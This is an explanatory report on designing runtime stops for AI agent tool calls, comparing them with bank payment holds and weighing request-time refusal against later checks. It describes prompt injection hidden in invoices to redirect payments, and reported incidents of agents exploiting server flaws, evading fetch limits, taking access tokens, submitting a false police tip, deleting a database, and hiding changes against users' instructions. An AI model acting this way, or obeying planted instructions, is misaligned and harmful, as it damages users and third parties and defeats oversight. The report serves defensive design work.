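# Stopping harmful AI agent actions while they run: lessons from bank payment holds and warnings

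## How agents act and how bank payments are stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. These tools let it do damage directly, such as deleting a folder, forwarding a customer list or sending money to the wrong person. The people who build and run agents have two broad ways to prevent this. The model can decline a task when someone asks for it, or the software around the model can intercept individual actions during the task, before they take effect.

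Banks have long used the second approach. Criminals persuade people to send them money, and banks respond with warnings, questions and holds on suspicious transfers. Their record is useful because it concerns actions that customers had properly authorised. To judge how much of it applies to agents, we need to know how an agent carries out a task and how a scam payment leaves an account. The same unpaid invoice can illustrate both.

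### An agent pays an invoice

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from the printing firm. The agent can use the company's mailbox, supplier ledger and bank account.

The agent then works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents one version for programmers. In it, the model first receives the request, the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. It then produces text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a single action that the agent proposes to take outside its own text. The model only writes the name of a tool and the details to fill in, here a payee, an account number and an amount. An ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next call. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

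To pay the invoice, the agent might make five tool calls: search the mailbox, open the attachment, look up the supplier in the ledger, send £4,200 to the account number on the invoice, and mark the bill as paid. It then sends the bookkeeper a closing message saying the bill is paid. Longer jobs use dozens of calls, and no one has to check any of them.

The company can interrupt this sequence at several points, beginning before the first call. The model can decline the task (request-time refusal), and a separate check can screen the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes running such a check either before the agent starts or alongside it. Running it alongside saves time, but the agent may already be working when the request fails the check.

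The planning stage is another chance to intervene. Anthropic offers a mode in which the agent explores and writes a plan first. In this mode, most file edits go to the developer's approval routine, even if a standing rule would otherwise allow them. But if the agent writes the plan before opening the invoice, the plan can't show the account number, so approving it does little to determine where the money will go.

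Anthropic's software checks each tool call in a fixed order: the developer's own code, deny rules, rules that require a question, the session's general mode, allow rules, and finally a routine that can refer undecided calls to a person. A matching deny rule blocks a call even if the developer's code has approved it. A call approved by an allow rule never reaches the person, so a company that puts payments on the allow list for convenience cannot count on its bookkeeper to catch the odd ones.

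Software can also inspect what a tool returns, such as the invoice's text, before it can influence the payment. OpenAI warns that in a system of several agents, checks on the incoming request run only for the first agent in the chain, so it advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect. Finally, a developer can cap the number of rounds in the loop, but this is a crude stop because it applies regardless of what the next action is.

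The task can continue after any of these stops. When the software denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Four ways to stop the payment

A runtime stop is any point during an agent's work at which a person or program can block or delay a proposed action. There are four kinds, and the fourth call in the example, which sends £4,200, shows how they differ.

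A block rejects the payment outright. The company might allow the agent to pay only accounts already in its ledger. If the account number on the invoice is not in the ledger, the payment fails and no person has to review it.

A confirmation prompt asks a person to approve or reject the payment. *Agent interrupts*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Genkit, gives a similar example. A money-transfer tool pauses when the agent first calls it, requests approval, and completes the transfer only after the user's program sends back approval.

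A hold keeps the payment pending until someone decides. A prompt usually goes to the person at the screen, who wants the job finished, while a hold can wait for the finance director to come in on Monday and call the printing firm before deciding. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes approvals for agents that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running.

A delayed payment goes out after a fixed time, such as two hours, unless someone cancels it. A held payment stays in the account until someone releases it. A delay therefore requires less action from people, but it protects only if someone is watching and finds a reason for suspicion before the time runs out.

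An unanswered prompt becomes either a hold or a block depending on how the software handles it, whether or not the designer chose that behavior. Genkit sets no expiry on a paused task, so a prompt that the bookkeeper ignores becomes a hold. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system reject the action if the review times out, which turns an ignored prompt into a block.

### Instructions hidden in the invoice

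The bookkeeper's request is harmless, so a model has no reason to refuse it, but the invoice it later reads may contain a malicious instruction. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice so that the assistant replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. Employees who process invoices in bulk cannot be relied on to check every account number.

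In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* points out that this takes a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for such attacks, includes a simulated bank with 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals. One of the tasks is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

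A model can obey instructions in an invoice because it doesn't separate commands from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Developers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model takes in the bookkeeper's request and the invoice as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Training can teach a model to give less weight to orders in documents, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this weakness. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds privileges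 and an outsider can manipulate it into using them. OpenAI has reached much the same view, and Fortune (2025) quoted its statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to extract private information. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in most known cases these attacks fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. When the agent doesn't refuse, the software either shows the user what information is about to be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks it. OpenAI gives no counts, but it describes a 2025 attack that worked half the time in testing, using an email written as a routine follow-up on staffing matters.

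The refusals in that account happen during a task, when the model encounters the planted text, whereas request-time refusal happens before the agent has read anything. Even a properly authorised payment may not be what the user wanted. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on a payment system for agents, found that its test agents could produce payments with valid signatures that the user had never intended.

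### A customer pays a fraudster

In a case without an agent, the bookkeeper receives an email that seems to come from the printing firm. It says the firm has changed banks and needs the money today. She logs in and sends £4,200 to the new account herself.

She has fallen for an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which criminals trick victims into sending the payment themselves. HSBC's *What is an authorised push payment (APP) scam?* contrasts this with frauds in which criminals get into an account and take money without the owner's knowledge. It also notes that scammers often hurry people so they have no time to think. UK consumers lost £460 million to APP scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the country's payments regulator.

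The usual security checks don't help here, because they verify that the person logging in is the bookkeeper, and she is. Her transfer goes through Faster Payments, the UK system that moves money between banks in near real time, and reaches the fraudster within seconds. Criminals then move the money through further accounts. Frontier Economics found that after the UK made reimbursement of victims compulsory in October 2024, the sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

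So the bank does best to act before the money leaves. Anything it adds that slows a payment or makes the payer reconsider is called payment friction. When the bookkeeper enters the new details, the bank can compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account, a service called Confirmation of Payee. The Payment Systems Regulator expected this service to cover nearly all Faster Payments by October 2024, according to its page *I’ve fallen victim to an APP scam, what should I do?*. Before she presses send, the bank can show a warning or ask what the payment is for. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they had moved from simple amount thresholds to interventions chosen by type of scam, value and customer risk. In riskier cases, specialist staff speak to the customer directly, which people in the trade call "breaking the spell".

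The bank can also keep the money where it is while it makes enquiries. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions. To do so, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the business day after it receives the order. A payment isn't suspicious just because it is unusual. The bank then has until the end of the fourth business day after receipt to contact the payer, the police or the other bank. It must tell the payer why it has stopped the payment and what it needs from her, unless the law forbids that or it comes to suspect her too. Once it has established that it should pay, it must do so at once. The regulations call this a delay, but by the definitions above it is a hold with a deadline, because the bank has to decide whether to execute or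 refuse the order.

### How far the comparison holds

In both cases, a party authorized to make payments starts a harmful one because a third party gave it false information, so checks on identity and permission detect no problem. OpenAI draws a similar comparison with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Her employer expects some customers to mislead her, so it limits how much she can give away. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position, and to build those.

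The two cases are also similar after a block, because the block doesn't remove the false information that the customer or agent is acting on. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may make a refused payment through another provider instead. An agent that receives a rejection message may similarly look for another route.

Agents act faster than bank customers, who make a few payments and can take a phone call about one of them. An agent can propose several actions at once, and stopping one may leave the rest running. Strands Agents' *Interrupts* describes a toolkit in which tool calls running at the same time as an interrupted one still go ahead. Holding the £4,200 payment would not, by itself, stop the agent from emailing out the supplier ledger in the meantime.

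Scams and prompt injection also differ in scale. A fraudster generally has to win over victims one by one, whereas a single hidden instruction can reach every agent that opens the document, and agents built on the same model are likely to share a weakness. The Decoder, a technology news site, has called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. David C's explanation supports that criticism on at least one point, because a bookkeeper knows that an invoice has no authority to give her orders, while a model has only a trained tendency to treat it as having none.

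For the design of stops, the most important difference is who has been deceived. A bank that warns its customer is addressing the victim of the deception, who may trust the fraudster more than the bank. With an agent, the deceived party may be the agent, and the bookkeeper knows nothing about it. That could make her easier to help, since no one has won her trust, but it could also make her useless as a check. If a prompt shows the printing firm's name and £4,200, she will approve it, because those match what she asked for and the only thing wrong is an account number she has no reason to remember. Evidence that bank warnings work, or that they fail, therefore can't be assumed to apply to confirmation prompts.

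Some harms fall outside the comparison with bank payments. A user who asks an agent to forge invoices is the wrongdoer, and the FCA's rules on holding payments exclude fraud by the payer. The agent can refuse this request at the start because, unlike the bookkeeper's, the request itself shows the harm. Agents also make damaging mistakes with no attacker involved. Joint guidance from national cyber agencies, which Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026, calls for human approval of any action where an error would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records. The designer still has to decide how much protection should come from refusing requests at the start and how much from stops between a tool call and its effect.

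## Deciding what refusal at the request stage can do

When a model receives a request, it has the wording, any earlier conversation, its standing instructions and its list of tools, but no information about what it will later read or do. How much harm it can prevent by refusing therefore depends on which of four ways the harm first becomes visible. The request itself may show it. The agent may choose a harmful step while carrying out a harmless request. Something the agent reads during the task may introduce the harm. Or the harm may be visible only when someone compares several requests that are each harmless alone.

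### Harm in the request

Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to create invoices from a printing firm for work the firm never did, then pay them into the employee's own account. The request gives the agent nearly all the information it needs to refuse before it has done anything. If the company instead relies on blocking the payment, the agent may already have copied the firm's letterhead, created a supplier record and emailed the finance team, and someone will have to find and undo all of that.

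Declining also takes little extra computation, because the model has to read the request anyway and a refusal adds only a few sentences of output. It works even when no one is on duty. A confirmation prompt needs a person to answer it, and here that person is committing the fraud and would approve every step.

Refusing a harmful request ends the whole task, while blocking an action leaves the agent free to try another way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handle transactions. Software blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No one has replicated this result, according to the review, but it gives some reason to think that an agent that has accepted a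 harmful task will keep looking for ways to finish it.

Some harmful tasks need no tool call that software could intercept. If a user asks for a convincing letter telling the printing firm's customers that its bank details have changed, he can copy it from the screen and send it from any email account. Likewise, he can copy malicious code and run it on his own machine. A filter can check the finished text before he sees it, but it has little more information than the model had. For this kind of harm, refusal is the main safeguard, and runtime stops on the agent's tools add almost no protection.

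A developer can also redirect a request to a less powerful model, which is milder than refusing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, does this openly when requests fall under its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. The user still gets an answer, along with a notice that it came from the less powerful model.

### Harm in a step the agent chooses

An agent can do damage on a task that no one would refuse. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which presents a system for checking tool calls, argues that the typical agent incident is an accident in which an over-eager agent expands a benign instruction into a destructive series of actions. Real cases exist, but the works Yang cites for this claim are test environments rather than records of real incidents, so it is uncertain whether such accidents are typical.

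The best-documented cases are in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. It describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The models also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

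According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. On July 18 the model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

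Refusal at the request stage could have prevented this only if the model had declined to work on random web pages at all. Anthropic had tried to rule out harm in advance with a list of prohibitions. The model was not to buy anything, sign in to or open an account, give out personal details or send anything that could cause damage, but these instructions didn't cover ordinary forms. Once the page was open, the model had enough information to tell this form from a newsletter sign-up, and it could have stopped there. Anthropic says the model appears to have been producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the police would have received the same false statement whatever the model intended.

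Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The Philadelphia department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip went no further only because the police site had marked it as spam, which Anthropic could not have counted on.

Most of the other cases have a different cause, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, and used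 it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used it to run commands on the server.

The requests were for a statistics project and a scientific analysis, and no sensible policy would refuse either at the request stage. But partway through, the agent met a fee or a tool it couldn't reach. It could have stopped there and reported the problem to the user, which would also have been a kind of refusal. Training can make this more common, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training for this purpose.

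Anthropic doesn't expect training to be enough, at least in the short term. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tooling that blocked all the described cases in the company's own tests, and that it has cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior. Blocking the cases that prompted the tooling is weak evidence that it will block the next workaround, which will probably look different. The judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" is also Anthropic's own. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

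Acceptable steps are harder to tell from harmful ones when the task itself is an attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left it with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Refusing the request would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the model could do. The testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses on generally released models, so the nine runs don't measure how often those safeguards would have prevented the harm.

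In an earlier set of cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the models sometimes tried to end the task midway. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where no one has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

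### Harm in what the agent reads

The bookkeeper's request looks the same whether the invoice is clean or contains a planted instruction. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about security reviews that helps explain why this matters.

Their example is a skill, meaning a reusable package of instructions and code that an agent can load. The code always sends an email. The model composes the message from a written specification, which prescribes a fixed template in the safe version and includes an instruction to copy a password into the message in the malicious one. The code and the interface are identical, so a reviewer who examines only those will reach the same judgment on both versions. If the reviewer must never remove the checks from a skill that leaks, he has to keep them on the safe version as well.

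The same reasoning applies to a model deciding whether to accept a task. If two situations give it the same information, it can't reliably accept one and refuse the other. If one invoice in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, a model that refused every request to pay an invoice would block 9,999 legitimate payments for every theft it prevented. If it accepted them all, a later check would have to catch the theft.

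The theorem doesn't cover evidence that distinguishes the two versions. If the bookkeeper pastes the invoice's text into her request, the model can read the planted instruction before it acts. It may then decline the request, or it may obey the instruction. In the usual case, where the agent fetches the invoice itself, the relevant facts are all available only just before a tool call runs. Li and colleagues point out that software can then inspect the exact details of the call, what the agent has already read and what the user originally asked for, and can still change the outcome.

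The model may still detect the planted text partway through and refuse, as in most of the known attacks OpenAI describes, but a designer shouldn't rely on that alone to protect a bank account.

### Harm spread over several requests

Suppose the company requires the finance director's approval for any payment above £5,000. An employee asks the agent to pay £4,800 to a new supplier on Monday, and makes the same request on each of the next three days. Each request is the kind the agent handles every week, but by Thursday £19,200 has left the account without the director seeing any of it.

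Whether the model could refuse depends on which earlier requests it can access. If all four requests come in one conversation, the pattern is visible and the model might ask about it by the third. If the employee starts a new conversation each day, each one contains only a single unremarkable payment. If the employee spreads the requests over colleagues' accounts, or over agents from different companies, the model has no chance of detecting the pattern. More memory would help in some of these cases, but it would also bring in innocent patterns, such as a printing firm that bills in installments.

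Runtime checks can have the same weakness. Yang describes a component that looks for dangerous sequences of individually benign actions, such as reading a file of passwords, re-encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. It recognizes seven such sequences and keeps a separate history of actions for each session, so a user who spread the steps over several sessions would probably escape detection.

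The problem is easier to solve for payments, because the company's ledger records them all, whichever conversation they came from. A check on the total paid to each new supplier would catch the employee by the second day. Other kinds of harm may leave no such record, as when someone collects the parts of a phishing campaign in a dozen innocent-looking conversations.

### Objections to relying on refusal

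The model judges the words of a request, and honest and dishonest people often use the same words. A company that trains staff to spot fraud needs fake invoices. A security tester needs code that breaks into computer systems, as the AI Security Institute did. If the model refuses them, they get no help with any of the task, whereas a later stop might have interrupted only one step, such as sending the fake invoice to someone outside the company. A more cautious model turns away more of these people.

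Developers can try to reduce that drawback by narrowing their restrictions, but Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows a difficulty. Besides restricting the model openly, the company limited its effectiveness on certain requests without telling the user, though the model still answered them. Fortune reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't.

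Anthropic came to agree that choosing invisible safeguards was the wrong tradeoff, and it apologized. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a blog about AI, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take time to build. It said invisible ones could be targeted more narrowly, with "very few false positives", which let it release the model sooner.

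The explanation amounts to an admission that any visible refusal shows a determined user where the limit is, so he can rephrase and try again with almost no effort. Hiding the limit keeps that information from him, but also from the honest user, who can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about. Hidden limits are worse for agents than for chat, because a deliberately weakened answer early in a task can feed into dozens of later tool calls, and the user may blame her data for the result. The 0.03% figure is also of limited comfort, because it is a share of all traffic. For the few people whose work falls in the restricted area, the limit could affect most of what they do.

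A deeper objection is that refusal relies on the judgment of the model that might be at fault. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records or hid a code change to pursue a motivation of their own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. No one can expect a model to refuse a step it is taking on its own initiative. Even without such a motive, a model may fail to refuse, because refusal is only a trained tendency. Anthropic says that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the ideals in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A software rule that limits which accounts the agent can pay applies regardless of what the model concludes.

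Refusal can still be worthwhile despite this objection, because it takes few resources and even an unreliable safeguard can prevent a great deal of harm. But the objection does show that a company shouldn't treat the model's willingness to refuse as a reason to give it wider access.

### How often models refuse

To decide how much to rely on refusal, a designer needs to know what share of harmful tasks the model refuses and what share of legitimate tasks it refuses by mistake. Because nearly all requests are legitimate, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block more legitimate tasks than harmful ones. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the model refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful tasks and turns away 999 legitimate ones. If the rate of mistaken refusals falls to 0.1%, it turns away about 100 legitimate tasks. When harmful requests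 are this rare, the rate of mistaken refusals largely determines whether users will find the system acceptable.

The earlier benchmarks focused on whether agents would go along with harm. AgentHarm, from 2024, has more than 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories and grades how readily an agent carries them out. Agent-SafetyBench, from the same year, ran 16 agents through 2,000 test cases, and none scored above 60%. Both are useful as history, but the models they tested are several generations old, so the scores are a poor basis for predicting what a current model will do.

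Developers have since begun to test agents separately from chat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers requests that violate the company's usage policy, and includes further safety evaluations for coding and operating a computer. Separate testing makes sense because a model that declines to explain a crime in conversation may still commit part of it when the request is presented as a list of routine tasks.

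More recent figures mostly concern what agents do after accepting a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of an Anthropic system card, reports a total failure rate of 0.8% for the final Claude Mythos Preview in one test, against 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. Another test measured destructive behavior in Anthropic's coding tool. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's response and let the model continue. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The tests differ, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that newer models behave much better and that even these are considerably less dependable once a harmful course of action is under way, which is an argument for refusing early.

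According to the same summary, Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). Agents produce many outputs per task. If a task takes 50 outputs and each has a 0.01% chance of circumventing restrictions, this would happen in about one task in 200. The true rate could be well below 0.01% of completions. It could also be higher, because monitoring can miss cases, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the police tip.

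These figures don't show how often an agent would refuse harmful requests in a particular company's work. A company can measure this by writing pairs of tasks that are identical except for the detail that makes one harmful, such as creating a fake invoice to use in a training course and creating one to send for payment. It can then run both tasks through the agent with its real instructions and simulated tools. The test should record whether the agent refused at the start or partway through, because an agent that refuses after its third tool call may already have taken actions that need to be undone.

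### Dividing the work

For most harms, the assignment in the table depends on whether the request reveals the harm. For the rest, it depends on whether the agent must later take an action that software can intercept. Where the table assigns a harm to a runtime stop alone, the model may still decline partway through, which is useful, but the designer should not depend on it.

| Where the harm first shows | Example | Assign to | Reason |
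|---|---|---|---|
| In the request, and the product is text | A letter announcing false bank details | Refusal | The user can copy the text and use it elsewhere, so there is no later action to stop |
| In the request, and the agent must use tools | Forged invoices that the agent enters and pays | Both | Refusal comes before any side effect, and a stop can catch the tasks that the model wrongly accepts |
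| In a step the agent chooses | The false police tip; the database query without the fee | Runtime stop | The request is harmless, and training an agent to stop at restrictions doesn't yet work reliably |
| In material the agent reads | An invoice that redirects the payment | Runtime stop | The request is the same whether the invoice is clean or not |
| Across several requests | Four payments just below the approval limit | Both | The model can decline if one conversation shows the pattern, and a check on the running total covers separate conversations |

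## Choosing which actions to stop

A runtime stop protects a company only if every consequential tool call has to pass a check outside the model immediately before the call takes effect. The check has to be outside the model because whatever misled the model about the task, such as a planted instruction, can also mislead it about its next step. It has to come last because the payee, account number and amount aren't final until then. Most calls should pass in a fraction of a second, and the designer has to decide which ones to stop.

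### Keeping the check in the path of every call

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to both Smith and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

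The agent had found its own way in, so a prompt attached to an official database tool might never have appeared. In the invoice example, a check on the payment tool also fails if the agent can log in to the bank's website through its browser with a saved password. The designer should list every route to each dangerous effect and close the ones the agent doesn't need. It is safest to keep the bank password in the program that does the checking, so that the agent never holds it.

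Some checks let a call through when the check itself fails. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, test small programs that inspect an airline agent's calls, and if a program crashes, the call goes ahead. JevAct, the checking system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), returns a suspect change to the agent at most twice, then lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. These choices keep an experiment running. On a company's bank account, they would let a payment through because of a software fault or because the agent kept trying. A payment check that can't produce a result should reject the call.

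Circumstances can also change between the check and the action. Suppose the finance director approves a payment to the printing firm, and the payment tool looks up the firm's account number only when it runs. If someone alters the ledger in between, the money goes to an account the director never approved. PACE, the system Li and colleagues built, deals with this by storing each detail of the call, or a reference to one version of a record, and using the stored copy from then on. If the relevant records or rules change before the tool runs, PACE cancels the call. It also blocks any call whose effects nobody has described in advance.

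Freezing works only within one running program. Two agents could each see £5,000 left in the month's budget and each spend it, unless the payment system sets the money aside when it approves the first payment. Li and colleagues specified such reservations but left them out of the version they tested.

### Four criteria and six actions

How much interruption an action justifies depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much is at stake, where the data or money goes, and whether the user authorized it.

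An action that someone can fully reverse rarely needs a stop. PACE lets a call through at once if all its effects are reversible, nothing goes to an outside recipient and nothing lasting remains. The stake is the worst plausible result, which may depend on quantity as much as on the kind of action. For example, an agent can use the same tool to email one customer or 3,000. The destination matters because a mistake inside the company's own systems is usually easier to contain than one that has reached someone outside.

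Authority is the easiest of the four to overlook, because software often treats anything an agent can do as permitted. The PocketOS agent had a working key, but nothing in Smith's account suggests that anyone had asked it to delete a database. A request to pay the printing firm's invoice doesn't authorise the agent to send the firm a list of the company's other suppliers, even though the agent can read the list and send email.

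The table applies these criteria to six actions the bookkeeper's agent might propose.

| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | Stake | Destination | Authority | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the invoice | Nothing to undo | Low | Inside the company | Requested | Free passage |
| Pay £4,200 to the account the printing firm has used for years | Seldom | Moderate | Known account | Requested | Free passage, within a cap on the total |
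| Delete 300 old drafts from a shared folder | Only with a good backup | Colleagues' work | Inside the company | She asked for a tidy-up but named no files | Confirmation prompt |
| Pay £4,200 to a new account number printed on the invoice | Seldom | Moderate | Unknown account | She asked for the payment but didn't choose the account | Hold |
| Email a price notice to 3,000 customers | No | Complaints, lost trust | Known customers | Requested | Delay |
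| Email the supplier ledger to an address in the invoice | No | Confidential data | Unknown outsider | None | Block |

The two £4,200 payments are equally hard to reverse, but only one goes to an account that the company has reason to trust. A rule that stopped both would interrupt nearly every invoice payment, and the bookkeeper would soon approve them without looking.

The new account number should be put on hold so that someone can ring the printing firm on a phone number that didn't come from the invoice. A prompt is enough for the drafts, since the bookkeeper can spot the one that a colleague still needs in a list of file names. She has already authorised the mailing of the price notice, so a half-hour delay with a preview gives her time to notice a wrong figure without requiring her to do anything if all is well.

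The system blocks the ledger email because nothing in her request calls for it, and asking her would only give her a chance to approve it by mistake. A firm that regularly sends its ledger to an auditor would need an exception for the auditor's address. These choices depend on the business, and the designer should expect to revise them.

### Writing the criteria as rules

Software can apply such criteria through rules with three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a proposed transfer. The condition tests the details of the call and the state of the system. The response is what the software does if the condition holds.

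*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son Bob, but a new employee might also be called Bob. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and its response is to ask the user. Other responses end the task, run a substitute action or have the model re-examine its step. A rule can have several conditions, all of which must hold before it takes effect.

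Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. They gave the code agent 750 risky instructions, split evenly across 25 categories, and AgentSpec's rules intercepted more than 90% of the unsafe programs. In the household tests, which covered dangers such as fire and electric shock, the agent no longer carried out any hazardous task, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds on average.

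These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, and a company doesn't get such a list in advance. The rules also flagged harmless code. The published counts add up to 333 flagged programs, and the researchers who inspected these judged 58 safe to run.

Having a model write the rules saves labor, but the rules can be too narrow or too broad. When Wang and colleagues gave this job to OpenAI's o1, now an old model, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. Another, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. People still need to review such rules, although this may not take long. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a newer enforcement system, reports that turning a benchmark's policy documents into rules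 took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many policies govern the order in which an agent takes actions. For example, a customer-service agent may look up a purchase only after verifying who is asking. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules.

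Agent-C keeps a record of each call, its result and the relevant state of the database. When the model proposes another call, a program called a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate a different call. One rule allows an order lookup only after a successful identity check, and only if the identified customer owns the order. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

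The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records under a written policy. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 tasks to each set in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed the harmful goal in five of the 17 hostile retail tasks when it had only written instructions, and in none with Agent-C. Its success on ordinary retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

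All the agents running under Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of tasks. With the three smaller models used to compare the two systems, agents running under AgentSpec followed them in 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks. The 100% is not very surprising, because Agent-C releases a call only after the solver has found that it complies. It shows that the enforcement works, but Agent-C would enforce a badly written rule just as strictly. The AgentSpec figure also depends on how well Kamath and colleagues, who were testing a rival system, translated the policy into AgentSpec's language. With one of the smaller models, Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds without any guardrail.

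A company could use the same kind of rule in the invoice example, where the agent's fourth call pays the bill and its fifth marks the bill as paid. If software blocks the fourth call, the agent might still make the fifth, and the ledger would show a payment that never happened. Allowing the fifth call only after a successful payment would prevent this.

### Choosing among several responses

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety monitor, also called NEXUS, that can allow an agent's plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or return it to the agent for revision. A plan is a list of proposed tool calls, labelled to show which are irreversible or involve sensitive data.

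Nine rules check for problems such as missing permissions, deletions and overspending, and another check scans the details of each call for passwords and suspicious addresses. Each problem gets a severity. A simple statistical model also estimates the risk of the whole plan on a scale from 0 to 1. Two critical problems lead to a block. One critical problem leads to a block if the risk score is at least 0.75, and otherwise to a confirmation prompt. A high-severity problem produces a prompt, and a medium one sends the plan back for revision. If no rule finds a problem, a score of 0.70 or more still produces a prompt, and everything else passes.

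NEXUS separated safe from unsafe plans well, with an F1 score of 0.949 on 128 test plans that the researchers generated from templates. (F1 combines missed dangers and false alarms in one number, and a perfect score is 1.) It chose the right one of the four responses only 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the rules without the risk score.

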